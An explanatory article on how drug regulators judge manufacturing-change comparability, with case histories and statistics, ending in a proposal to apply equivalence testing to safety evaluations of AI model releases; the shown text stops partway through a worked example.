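For ordinary tablets and capsules, the FDA relies much more on rules that classify changes in advance. Its *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1995), the original guidance in the SUPAC ("scale-up and postapproval changes") series, sorts changes into three levels by their likely effect on quality and performance. Level 1 changes are unlikely to have any detectable effect, Level 2 changes could have a significant effect, and Level 3 changes are likely to have one.

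The level of a change determines the evidence and paperwork required. For the smallest changes, the company tells the FDA in its annual report. For others, it files a "changes being effected" supplement, which the FDA may reject after review. The most serious changes need the FDA's approval beforehand.

| Change | Extra dissolution testing | Study in people | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler changes by up to 5% of tablet weight | None | No | Annual report |
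| Filler changes by 5–10% (most drugs) | Depends on the drug | No | Prior approval |
| Filler changes by more than 10% | One liquid | Yes | Prior approval |
| Batch up to 10 times the size of the trial batch | None | No | Annual report |
| Batch more than 10 times that size | One liquid | No | Changes being effected |
| Move to another campus, same equipment and procedures | One liquid | No | Changes being effected |
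| Mixing time outside the validated range | One liquid | No | Changes being effected |
| Equipment that works on a different principle | Five liquids | No | Prior approval |
| Switch from wet granulation to pressing dry powder | One liquid | Yes | Prior approval |

For most of these changes, the company must also check the stability of at least one batch. It can skip the human study if it has already verified that laboratory dissolution predicts blood levels for its product.

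The limits differ by ingredient. A Level 1 change allows 5 percentage points for filler but only 0.25 for magnesium stearate, a lubricant that repels water and can slow the release of the drug from a tablet. The Level 2 limits are twice the Level 1 limits, which suggests that the FDA chose them partly for convenience. For warfarin, lithium and other drugs with a narrow range between an ineffective dose and a harmful one, any change in these ingredients beyond the Level 1 limits counts as Level 3.

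A pilot batch should normally be at least a tenth the size of a production batch and contain at least 100,000 tablets. A company that tested a batch of 100,000 tablets can therefore sell batches of up to a million after a Level 1 change, if the formula, procedures and type of equipment stay the same.

SUPAC is stricter than Q5E about gradual drift in a tablet's ingredients. Companies must measure each change in the formula from the approved target, not from the last permitted change. If the target is 1% magnesium stearate, a company can move to 1.25% under Level 1, but it can't then make another Level 1 change to 1.5%.

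Niles (2025) explains in a conference presentation that when a company files several changes to an approved drug together, the most restrictive of their reporting categories applies. This rule determines how the changes are reported, but two individually minor changes might still interact. Under the 1995 guidance, companies combining changes should ask the FDA what tests they need.

Congress wrote this graded approach into law in 1997. Since 2004, an FDA rule has required companies to assess how each manufacturing change affects a drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and potency. In March 2026, the FDA published a Federal Register notice, *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances* (2026), asking whether it should revise the SUPAC guidances. The agency still considers their core principle relevant, but most of them date from 1995 to 1997, and newer international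 guidelines may conflict with parts of them. The FDA reopened the comment period in June.

### Comparing how tablets dissolve

Dissolution testing measures how quickly a tablet releases its drug into a liquid. To compare an old and a new tablet, the FDA suggests a similarity factor,

*f*₂ = 50 × log₁₀{100 / √[1 + (1/*n*) Σ(*R*ₜ − *T*ₜ)²]},

where *R*ₜ and *T*ₜ are the percentages of the old and new tablets' drug dissolved at time *t*, and *n* is the number of times. Identical curves score 100, and a gap of 10 percentage points at every time scores almost exactly 50, the lowest score that suggests similarity.

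Suppose the new tablet lags the old one by 6, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points at five successive times. The squared gaps average 24, so the factor is 50 × log₁₀(100/√25) ≈ 65, and the tablets count as similar. But averaging can hide a large gap at one time. If the curves differ by 20 points after 15 minutes and match at the other four times, the factor is about 52, and the tablets still count as similar. The early gap could matter for a painkiller that people expect to work quickly.

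### Bioequivalence and the two one-sided tests

For the most serious changes to tablets, the company has to show bioequivalence, meaning that people absorb the drug to about the same extent and at about the same rate from both versions. In the design the FDA outlines, each volunteer takes a single dose of one version after an overnight fast, waits for the drug to clear the body, and then takes the other. Half start with the old version and half with the new. Researchers measure total exposure (the area under the curve of blood concentration over time) and peak concentration.

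Researchers then calculate the ratio of average exposure, new to old. The FDA usually requires the 90% confidence interval for this ratio to lie entirely within 80% to 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. The averages are geometric means, which researchers compare on a logarithmic scale, where the limits are −0.223 and +0.223.

An ordinary significance test assumes that two products are the same and looks for evidence that they differ. As with the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints, a finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. A company that wanted its product to pass would therefore have reason to recruit few volunteers and measure carelessly.

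Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The company has to reject two claims, each at the 5% level:

1. The new product's exposure is 80% of the old product's, or less.
2. It is 125%, or more.

One one-sided test checks whether the data reject a true ratio at or below the lower limit, and a second checks whether they reject one at or above the upper limit. If the data reject both, the true ratio probably lies between the limits. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the ratio fits between the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side. A product at or beyond either limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing, because the true ratio cannot be both too low and too high.

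Three invented studies show how much this changes the verdict. In each, the new tablet's measured exposure is 95% of the old one's, and a volunteer's results vary by about 25% from one dose to the next:

| Volunteers | *p*-value for a difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Bioequivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 75% to 121% | No | Not shown |
| 24 | 0.48 | 84% to 108% | No | Yes |
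| 200 | 0.04 | 91% to 99% | Yes | Yes |

The interval's half-width on the logarithmic scale is *t* × *s* × √(2/*N*), where *s* is the variation within a person (0.25 here), *N* is the number of volunteers and *t* is a multiplier from statistical tables. With 24 volunteers, the half-width is 1.717 × 0.25 × √(2/24) ≈ 0.124. The measured ratio of 95% is −0.051 on that scale, so the interval runs from −0.175 to 0.073, or from 84% to 108%.

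The study with eight volunteers found no significant difference but could not rule out a 25% drop in drug exposure. The largest study found a significant difference but showed that it was too small to matter. A significant result is evidence only that the difference isn't zero, so two batches can differ significantly and still be equivalent if the difference is acceptably small.

The whole interval has to fit within the limits, so in practice the measured ratio of a generic drug to the original must be much closer to 100% than the limits are. With 24 volunteers and the variation above, it would have to lie between about 91% and 110%, a narrower range than the 20% difference people sometimes think the limits allow.

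Someone has to use medical knowledge to decide before the study how large a difference is harmless, because the method does not determine this. A limit that suits one drug may be too loose for another. The method also compares averages, and two products could have the same average exposure while a minority of patients absorb much less from one of them.

### When there are only a few batches

A bioequivalence study can recruit more volunteers, but a protein manufacturer may have only a handful of batches to compare. Even many measurements of three batches show little about how a fourth will turn out.

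In 2017 the FDA proposed an equivalence test for laboratory comparisons of biosimilars, which are other manufacturers' copies of protein medicines, with the original products. For the most important attributes, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two products' averages would have to lie within 1.5 standard deviations of zero, with the standard deviation calculated from the original product's batches. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2018 after comments about the statistical methods and the number of batches companies would have to sample.

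The objection about numbers has force. With three batches of each product and typical variation, the interval extends

2.132 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.74

standard deviations either way. The products would fail even if their measured averages were identical. With ten batches of each, the interval extends only 0.78 standard deviations, so they would pass if the averages differed by less than 0.72.

In its next draft guidance, in 2019, the FDA suggested checking whether the new product's batches fall within a range based on the original's, such as the original's average plus or minus three standard deviations. It finalised that guidance in September 2025. A range is practical when there are few batches, but it can be too easy to satisfy. If the new product's true average has shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, each batch still has about a 93% chance of falling inside the range, and the chance that three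 batches all do is about 81%. The range is also wider when the original product varied more, which makes the test easier to pass.

With only three batches, the equivalence test can reject a good product and the range can let a doubtful one through, because there is too little data for any formula to be reliable. Q5E prescribes no statistical test, so companies can weigh batch results together with what they know of the process. That seems sensible for a well-understood product, but it gives the company that wants the change more room to interpret the results in its favour.

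### Biosimilars and clinical efficacy studies

A company developing a biosimilar has a harder task than one changing its own manufacturing process, because it can buy the original medicine but has no access to the process used to make it or the records of that process. Regulators therefore used to expect biosimilar developers to run a comparative efficacy study, a trial that compares how well the two products treat patients.

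The FDA has moved away from that expectation. When it issued its draft *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* in October 2025, it explained that such trials are less sensitive than modern laboratory methods at detecting differences between products. It repeated the point in a September 2026 draft strategy, described in Nellesen's *How Analytical Advances Reshape Biologic Patent Strategy* (2026).

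A laboratory assay can detect a difference between products that only a very large clinical trial would reliably detect. Suppose a biosimilar is 10% less potent, and an assay with a 3% error measures each product ten times. The gap is more than seven times its standard error, so the laboratory will almost certainly notice it. Many medicines are given at doses where slightly less works nearly as well, so the share of patients who respond might fall only from 60% to 58%. A trial would need about 9,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

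The argument holds only for differences that the laboratory can measure and whose effects it understands. The FDA's draft therefore sets conditions. Drug Topics' *FDA Releases Biosimilar Guidance Pushing to Streamline Development* (2025) reports that the products should be highly purified and well characterised, and that a comparison of blood levels in people should be feasible. The FDA may still want an efficacy study for a medicine that acts locally, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, because its concentration in the blood may reveal little about its effect at the target.

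RAPS (2026) reports that some groups commenting on the draft wanted laboratory comparison to become the explicit default, while PhRMA, which represents the makers of original medicines, wanted to keep efficacy studies for novel complex products such as antibodies with several targets. PhRMA's members gain if competitors face more expensive trials. FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs* reports an FDA estimate that streamlining these studies could save a company up to $150 million and two to four years. But PhRMA's point about complexity is reasonable, because the case for skipping trials is weaker when scientists understand a molecule less well.

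Other regulators have taken similar steps. Britain's medicines agency accepted in 2021 that efficacy studies are not always necessary, and the EMA has since supported a tailored approach, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The ICH plans a guideline on when such studies are useful. Once a biosimilar is on sale, its maker can change the process under much the same principles as any other protein manufacturer. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026) reports that the FDA confirmed this in October 2026 in final guidance based on Q5E. The principles of that 2005 guideline therefore remain current.

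### Cell and gene therapies

The laboratory-first approach is weakest for treatments made of living cells or of viruses that carry genes. Companies cannot purify living cells into a uniform substance as they can antibodies, and they often don't know which properties of the cells produce the benefit. The EMA has published a separate Q&A on comparability for these products. A summary, *EMA/CHMP publishes new Q&A Document on Comparability Considerations for ATMPs*, describes the product's biological activity as the key to judging how comparable two versions are and what further animal or clinical data a company needs.

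Comparisons between batches therefore depend much on potency tests. RTTNews' *FDA Issues Final Guidance For Cell And Gene Therapy Manufacturers* (2026) describes final FDA guidance recommending that manufacturers verify the potency of every batch before it reaches a patient. The guidance is not a comparability rule, but a company without a reliable potency test would struggle to show that two processes give equivalent products.

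Some of these therapies use the patient's own cells, so each batch treats one person. If one patient's batch is weaker than another's, the cause may be the new process or the patient's cells. A company can find out which by dividing cells from one donor and putting half through each process. It may use healthy volunteers' cells to avoid wasting a sick patient's, but the volunteers' cells may respond differently to the change.

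International rules for cell and gene therapies are still incomplete. In 2025 the ICH agreed to prepare an annex to Q5E for these therapies, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. *ICH looks to revamp its guidelines on cell and gene therapies* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that ICH members and observers had already issued more than 300 regional guidelines on them, some only in draft. A company that sells the same therapy in several regions may therefore have to justify one manufacturing change under several sets of rules.

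## Drugs and vaccines whose commercial batches differed from trial batches

Companies have often changed a drug or vaccine between its trials and its sale, and regulators have recorded the effects. A few of these changes injured patients, while others delayed a drug for years or made no measurable difference.

### The Cutter polio vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. In the 1954 field trial, more than 400,000 American children received vaccine made by Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis. When researchers announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked, the US government licensed it within hours, as *'Injections-While-You-Dance'* recounts. Other companies, including Cutter Laboratories in California, then began selling their own batches.

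Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the case, lists several causes, including an inactivation process that the manufacturers did not completely understand. In theory, formaldehyde kills a constant share of the virus each day. Suppose a litre starts with 10 million live particles and 1% survive each day of treatment. Ten particles should remain after three days, and only one in every 100,000 litres after six. Nobody can measure so little virus, so the manufacturer has to assume that the decline continued at the same rate. But clumps of debris can shield some particles from the formaldehyde and let them survive.

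The batches had passed the mandatory safety tests, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. Testers can check only a small part of each batch. If one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a sample of 500 doses has a 61% chance of containing none.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* estimates that about 120,000 contaminated doses went mainly to schoolchildren, who exposed another 100,000 people in their households. The outbreak severely paralysed 164 people and killed 10. *Vaccine Hesitancy* instead puts the number of people permanently disabled at 200 and adds that 70,000 children had mild polio.

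The pattern of cases suggested that the vaccine was the cause. Paralysis began 4 to 10 days after the injection, usually in the injected arm, and all the early patients had received Cutter's vaccine. Idaho normally had about 11 polio cases between April and June. In 1955 it had 88, and investigators attributed 84 of them to the vaccine. Federal officials had Cutter recall its vaccine in late April and temporarily suspended the national programme in May.

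The field trial was easily large enough to reveal live virus in the vaccine it tested. About 1 in 1,300 people exposed to Cutter's live virus suffered severe paralysis, so the same contamination would have paralysed many children in the trial. But no trial could have revealed a fault in batches that another company had not yet made.

### Efalizumab from two manufacturers

Efalizumab (Raptiva) was an antibody treatment for psoriasis. XOMA made it for the early trials, and Genentech took over production during the phase III trials meant to support approval. Genentech scaled up production and changed the cell culture, purification and formulation.

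In laboratory tests, the two companies' antibodies bound about equally well to human immune cells and had comparable biological activity, but they differed in their sugar chains, in their electrical charge and at one end of the protein. EMA's *Scientific Discussion* (2004) reports that the agency's committee judged the two products "not physicochemically comparable."

The FDA asked for a study in people, and Coghill, a trade journalist, reported that this would delay the application by about six months. The study missed its predefined criterion for comparability, and BioWorld reported that Genentech's antibody had reached slightly higher concentrations in the blood than XOMA's. The Pink Sheet's *Genentech/Xoma Xanelim BLA delay*, which uses an earlier brand name for the drug, records another postponement in April 2002. BioCentury's *Xanelim* explained that the result mattered because some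 patients in the phase III trials had received XOMA's antibody and others Genentech's, so the trials' results might not describe the product that Genentech would sell.

One trial had used both. After 12 weeks, these shares of patients had improved by at least 75% on the standard psoriasis score:

| Weekly treatment | Genentech groups | XOMA groups |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.0% of 32 | 6.7% of 90 |
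| 1 mg per kg of body weight | 9.6% of 52 | 26.1% of 180 |
| 2 mg per kg of body weight | 21.3% of 61 | 30.8% of 182 |

Surprisingly, the antibody that reached higher blood levels seemed to work less well, but the placebo patients it was compared with also did worse, which a change to the antibody can't explain. Subtracting the placebo rates shrinks the gap between the two versions from 16.5 percentage points to 9.8 at the lower dose, and from 9.5 to 2.8 at the higher. Chance or differences between the patient groups may explain much of the remaining gap.

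Larger trials provided better evidence. In one that used only Genentech's antibody, 26.6% of 369 patients reached the target, compared with 4.3% on placebo. Another 979 patients received it in two other trials. The EMA based its decision on data from Genentech's product and treated data from XOMA's as supporting evidence. It also concluded that the difference in blood levels did not seem to matter for the drug's effects.

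Efalizumab later harmed some patients, but probably not because of the change in manufacturer. In 2009 Genentech withdrew it from the US market, partly because of the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, according to *Biological Therapy of Psoriasis*. The drug's effect on immune cells probably caused the infections, and both versions had that effect. When EMA assessed the drug in 2004, only 158 patients had taken it for as long as 108 weeks. Even if none of them had developed the infection, the true rate among long-term users could have been as high as 1.9%, by the rule of three.

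### Alglucosidase alfa and the larger tanks

People with Pompe disease, a genetic disorder, lack enough of an enzyme that breaks down stored sugar, so the sugar builds up and weakens the heart and other muscles. Genzyme makes a replacement enzyme, alglucosidase alfa, in hamster cells. In 2006 European regulators approved the version made in 2,000-litre tanks for all patients. The FDA approved the version made in 160-litre tanks, which could not supply everyone. Genzyme sold both as Myozyme, and in the United States it reserved the scarce small-tank version for infants and children, as Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease* explains.

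Genzyme asked the FDA to accept the 2,000-litre version of its enzyme as the same product. The agency refused in 2008 because the enzyme's sugar chains differed, and required a separate application. The concern was reasonable, since cells use some of those sugars to take up the enzyme. Companies can study such differences in animals before testing in patients. Shire changed its process for another enzyme, and the new version carried more of two such sugars. Wright, Li and colleagues (2018) compared the versions in mice, rats and monkeys in *Nonclinical comparability studies of recombinant human arylsulfatase A addressing manufacturing process changes*.

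In 2010 the FDA approved Genzyme's large-scale product under a new name, Lumizyme, for patients whose disease began after infancy, based on a study of 90 patients aged 10 to 70. *FDA Approves Lumizyme* warned doctors not to use it in patients with infantile-onset disease or in children aged 8 or younger, who were to stay on Myozyme. Europe had used enzyme from 4,000-litre tanks since 2008, according to EMA's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2016).

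In August 2014 the FDA approved Lumizyme for all Pompe patients and ended a programme that had restricted its use (*FDA Expands Approval of Lumizyme to treat Pompe Disease Patients*, 2014). The agency now called Lumizyme and Myozyme "chemically and biochemically comparable," according to BioCentury's *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme* (2014). Genzyme told patients that the evidence included biochemical analysis, a trial in infants in Taiwan, and a study of patients who had switched from Myozyme to Lumizyme.

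The later finding does not show that the FDA was wrong in 2008. The finding concerned the comparison between the 160-litre version and one from 4,000-litre tanks, as EMA notes, while the FDA had refused the 2,000-litre version. The FDA also had clinical evidence in 2014 that it had lacked before. Comparable products need not be identical, so *Recommendations for Infantile-Onset and Late-Onset Pompe Disease* can still correctly describe Lumizyme as having different attributes. But the delay left American adults without a dependable supply until 2010, although European adults had one.

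### Changes that made no measurable difference

Omalizumab is an antibody for allergic asthma. The maker of a biosimilar version, CMAB007, changed its manufacturing process after approval and gave 114 healthy men one injection of either the new version or the original omalizumab. *A Three-Arm, Tiered Comparability Strategy Bridging Post-Approval Process Changes* reports these results:

| Measure | New version relative to original | 90% interval |
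|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | 99.8% | 91.5% to 108.9% |
| Peak concentration | 101.9% | 95.2% to 109.0% |

Both intervals were well within the usual limits of 80% to 125%. Each man received only one of the products, which is sensible for an antibody that stays in the blood for weeks. This design needs more volunteers than one in which everyone takes both, because people differ in how they absorb and clear a drug.

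The study is strong evidence that the new process did not change blood levels of the drug. A single dose in healthy men can't show whether patients would develop antibodies to the drug after months of treatment, so for that risk a long record of use is more reassuring. Adalimumab, sold as Humira since 2002, has such a record. More than 23,000 patients took it in about 70 trials, and as demand grew, its maker increased the scale of production and added factories. *Consistency of quality attributes for the glycosylated monoclonal antibody Humira® (adalimumab)*, a paper from the company that sells it, reports that quality stayed consistent through these changes.

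### Eprex and a rare anaemia

Epoetin is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Kidney patients have taken it since the late 1980s. For years hundreds of thousands of patients used it with no sign of antibodies against it, according to *Erythropoietin*, a researcher's personal history of the field.

Eprex was a brand of epoetin sold outside the United States. In 1998 its maker changed the stabiliser from human albumin to polysorbate 80 and glycine but left the active ingredient unchanged. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* attributes the change to concern that albumin might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder.

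Some patients then developed antibodies that blocked both the drug and their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they needed transfusions. Doctors had recorded only three cases in the first years of epoetin treatment, according to *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis*.

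*Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* collects estimates for kidney patients between 1998 and 2003. They range from 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one person treated for a year) for Eprex, and from 0.06 to 0.2 for Epogen and Procrit, American brands with the same active ingredient. Eprex accounted for more than 90% of all cases, and almost all the patients had injected it under the skin. According to *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease*, European authorities told doctors in 2002 to stop giving it to kidney patients that way.

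*Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* describes the two main explanations researchers have proposed. Polysorbate 80 may have drawn substances out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and these may have provoked an immune response, much as additives in some vaccines do. Or the new formulation may have been less stable, so that the epoetin molecules clumped together in warm conditions and the clumps provoked the antibodies.

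The company switched to coated stoppers, and the condition became rare again. This fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because doctors had also changed how they gave the drug and regulators had issued new safety guidance. If the stoppers caused the condition, a laboratory that compared only the old and new protein fresh from the factory could have missed the problem.

No ordinary trial would have settled the matter either. Even at the highest estimated rate, a trial that followed 1,000 patients for a year would have had only a 36% chance of seeing one case. Raising that chance to 95% would have required about 6,700 patient-years, and doctors might have dismissed a single case as bad luck. A study of blood levels like the one for CMAB007 would not have helped, because each volunteer in that study had one injection and guidelines advise doctors to suspect these antibodies only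 after at least eight weeks of treatment.

### The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine

*Interpretation guidance for MHRA regulatory considerations for phage therapeutic products*, a guide to the expectations of Britain's medicines regulator, advises companies to establish the full-scale manufacturing process before their pivotal trials. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech couldn't do that without delaying their COVID-19 vaccine. They prepared for mass production while the trials were running, which *Lipid Nanoparticle Delivery Systems to Enable mRNA-Based Therapeutics* describes as a departure from the traditional approach.

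The COVID-19 vaccine Comirnaty contains tiny fat particles carrying messenger RNA, which human cells use to make the virus's spike protein. EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021) states that the evidence of efficacy and safety came from vaccine made by "Process 1," while the commercial batches came from "Process 2." Process 2 was larger in scale. It copied the RNA from DNA grown in bacteria instead of DNA made by a laboratory copying reaction, and it purified the RNA by enzyme digestion and filtration instead of with magnetic beads.

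EMA describes several comparisons of the RNA from the two processes:

| Attribute | Process 2 compared with Process 1 |
|---|---|
| Genetic sequence | Comparable |
| Cap at the front of the RNA | Same structures, slightly more RNA with a cap |
| Tail at the other end | Slightly different pattern |
| Share of RNA intact | Lower in the first batches |
| Protein made from the RNA | Comparable size, but its identity needed further confirmation |

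*SARS-CoV-2* cites a leaked email from November 2020 that put the share of intact RNA at about 78% in clinical batches and 55% in proposed commercial ones. The manufacturers traced at least part of the drop to two of the RNA's building blocks. They had not classed the amounts as critical because they thought they were adding more than enough of both, but further production runs showed that both could run short. When they added more, the share of intact RNA rose closer to Process 1 levels.

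EMA raised a "major objection," a concern that blocks approval until the company resolves it. The agency wanted better evidence that commercial batches were comparable to trial batches, and more data on the broken pieces of RNA, which might in principle cause cells to make unintended proteins. It judged the risk low because the trial vaccine had contained such fragments too, with an acceptable safety record. Early tests also suggested that most fragments lacked the tail that helps cells use RNA, and any one unintended protein would be present in tiny amounts. But EMA wrote that it could not reach "a definitive conclusion" because experimental data were lacking.

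The manufacturers relied on biological, chemical and physical tests to show comparability, not on a clinical trial comparing the processes. They also supplied results from four recent commercial batches of the finished vaccine, which had only a few minor differences from the clinical batches, and a summary report on one validation batch. This was limited evidence by normal standards. On 21 December 2020, EMA's committee recommended a conditional authorisation, citing the emergency. It attached five obligations to supply more data on the vaccine's quality, with final deadlines between January and July 2021 and monthly reports on some points. A follow-up study by Pfizer (2021), which Australia's regulator later released, compared validation batches with a clinical batch and an early emergency-use batch. EMA recommended a standard authorisation in 2022.

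*Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology*, a later narrative review that criticizes the change, wrongly claims that the two processes "were not distinguished for regulators." EMA's report distinguishes them throughout and explains the objection EMA raised over their differences. The review also lists the fat molecule ALC-0315 among the changes that came with Process 2, but EMA records that both clinical and commercial batches used it.

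Critics have a better point about leftover DNA. EMA considered the limit on it "suitably low" and noted that the manufacturers routinely checked the RNA for it. But EMA did not think they had fully shown that the step that breaks down the DNA was reliable, and it asked for the results of further studies. EMA therefore knew about the issue when it recommended approval, but the issue was not completely settled.

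*Reports of Batch-Dependent Suspected Adverse Events of the BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine* argues that reports of suspected side effects in Denmark and Sweden varied between batches. Such reports don't establish that the vaccine caused the events. Early batches also went largely to older people and health workers, who differed from other people in their health and readiness to report. Comparing commercial batches with one another can't show the effect of moving from Process 1 to Process 2, because they were made with Process 2.

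Data from general use are more informative. In Israel in early 2021, the commercial vaccine was about 94% effective against symptomatic illness, close to the 95% in the main trial, so the new process evidently had not made it much less effective. MHRA's *Summary Public Assessment Report for Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine* describes Britain's extra monitoring plan for analysing safety data quickly. Monitoring in several countries later showed that the vaccine occasionally causes heart inflammation, mostly in young men. Moderna's vaccine has the same side effect, so the change of process is unlikely to be the cause.

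### Which evidence found which differences

Laboratory tests detected the differences in efalizumab, alglucosidase alfa and the COVID-19 vaccine before the new versions went on general sale, but could not show on their own whether those differences mattered to patients. The human studies of efalizumab and CMAB007 measured how much of the drug reaches the blood. About a hundred volunteers are enough to measure that well, but far too few to rule out rare harm. If none of 114 people has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be 2.6%.

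The contaminated polio vaccine and the anaemia from Eprex were discovered only after wide use had hurt people. Both harms were unusually easy to connect to a product. Polio paralysis that starts in the injected arm is distinctive, and pure red cell aplasia had been so rare that a cluster of cases among users of one brand stood out.

The same number of extra cases would have been hard to detect if the illness were common. If a manufacturing change raised the rate of heart attacks from 100 to 104.5 per 10,000 patient-years, an increase equal to the highest estimate for anaemia caused by Eprex, investigators would need about 790,000 patient-years on each version of the drug to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also need accurate records of which version each patient had taken.

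## A comparability test for AI releases

A drug company can keep relying on its earlier trials after changing its manufacturing process if it shows that the new product is similar enough to the old one. An AI developer could reason the same way about results from an earlier checkpoint. The steps below are a proposal, not an existing standard. They follow the order of Q5E, the guideline on protein medicines, and take their statistics from equivalence testing. The numbers in the examples are invented.

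1. Freeze the release version and record a hash of every file in it.
2. List every difference between it and the tested version.
3. Name the safety attributes that each difference could affect.
4. Fix a margin and a statistical method for each attribute.
5. Rerun all automated tests on the release version.
6. Use a bridging study to carry over the evidence that is too slow to repeat, such as human studies and expert red teaming.
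7. Decide which earlier results still hold.
8. Monitor the model after launch, and return to step 2 when anything changes.

### Freezing the release and listing the differences

Freezing means that nobody changes the weights, system prompt, classifiers or serving software until testing ends. The hashes let the developer confirm later that it shipped the files it tested. Even a late bug fix creates a new release version, so the developer must add it to the list and work out which tests to repeat. Developers racing to launch will dislike the delay. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already asks them to state how long they had to interpret their results before deployment, and a freeze would guarantee them some time.

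A list for a typical launch might look like this:

| Difference from the tested version | What it could affect | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Three more weeks of post-training | Ability, conduct and refusals | Reruns every automated test |
| Weights served at 8 bits instead of 16 | Refusals of borderline requests | Runs the refusal tests on the 8-bit copy |
| New web search tool | Ability, resistance to prompt injection | Reruns ability tests with the tool and adds injection tests |
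| Looser cyber classifier | What attackers can obtain | Repeats the red teaming of that classifier |

The developer deliberately loosened the cyber classifier, so the old evidence about it no longer applies. The other changes may not have invalidated the old results, and the comparison can show whether they did.

### Choosing attributes and margins

A safety attribute is a measurable property that a safety claim depends on, such as the share of harmful requests the model answers or the share of dangerous tasks it completes. The developer needs a separate margin for each attribute because a single overall score can hide a serious change in one of them.

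*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) uses the closest existing procedure to this one. Gringras preregistered a margin of ±2 percentage points, then ran six models through four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three kinds of harness. Across all models and benchmarks, two of the harnesses lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was within the margin. The third, which splits each task among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. But the effect on individual models could be very different from this average. On the sycophancy benchmark, the same harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

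The margin should come from the safety claim. If the developer has argued that a 2.5% failure rate is tolerable and the tested checkpoint failed 2% of the time, a rise of up to 0.5 percentage points is tolerable. This treats the checkpoint's failure rate as known, and a more cautious developer would use the upper bound on that rate instead. Only a change for the worse threatens a safety claim, so the developer needs only one of the two one-sided tests that bioequivalence studies use.

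The developer also has to choose the margin before it sees the results. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer models by altering their internal activity, suggested a margin of ±7 points after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell within it, and *PRISM* rightly labels the finding exploratory. In Q5E, the FDA similarly discourages companies from widening their acceptance limits after a process change unless they can justify it.

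*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what models can report about their own computation, avoids choosing a margin by publishing the tightest one its data support. Developers should publish that figure too, so that readers can apply their own stricter margins. But a release decision still needs a limit set beforehand.

### Rerunning the tests

The developer should test both versions with the same prompts, harness and grader, and hide from the grader which version wrote each answer. Reusing the checkpoint's old scores is riskier, because the grader or the software may have changed since, and a different grader can change the findings. Gringras found that replacing an AI judge with a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

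Some of the prompts should be new, so that training on earlier failures doesn't inflate the release version's results. The developer still has the old checkpoint and can compare both versions on the new prompts.

It also helps to run the old checkpoint twice, which shows how many prompts change from pass to fail by chance alone.

### Bridging the slow evidence

Suppose red teamers spend 500 hours on the checkpoint and find 40 attacks that work. The developer replays them on the release version, and 30 still work. The drop from 40 to 30 is weak evidence that the release version resists attacks better. The red teamers kept those 40 attacks because they worked on the checkpoint, so almost any change to the model will break some of them. Nobody has yet looked for attacks that work only on the release version.

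A fairer study would give ten red teamers four hours with each version, in random order, without telling them which is which. This would take 80 hours instead of another 500. The study would be too small to detect a slight weakening, but it could reveal that the release version is much easier to break, which is the main thing the developer needs to rule out before relying on the longer study.

Studies of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work are harder to shorten. The developer could give both versions an automated test of the same skills and carry over the human result if the scores are close. This is reasonable only if the automated test has tracked human results for earlier models. Otherwise, the developer should repeat part of the study with people. OpenAI took a roughly similar approach when it carried over its human studies for o3-mini, but it didn't publish a comparison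 to justify doing so.

### A worked example

A developer gives the same 5,000 harmful prompts to the tested checkpoint and the release version. The checkpoint gives a harmful answer to 100 (2.0%) and the release version to 115 (2.3%). The margin is 0.5 percentage points.

Someone who knows only these totals has to treat the results as two separate samples. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is then

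0.3% + 1.645 × √[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.023 × 0.977) / 5,000] ≈ 0.78%.

The developer has not shown that the two versions are comparable, because the true increase could be as large as 0.78 points, which is more than the margin. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.30), but that does not establish that the versions are equivalent.

The developer knows more than the totals, because it can match the results prompt by prompt:

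| | Release version passes | Release version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tested checkpoint passes | 4,875 | 25 |
| Tested checkpoint fails | 10 | 90 |

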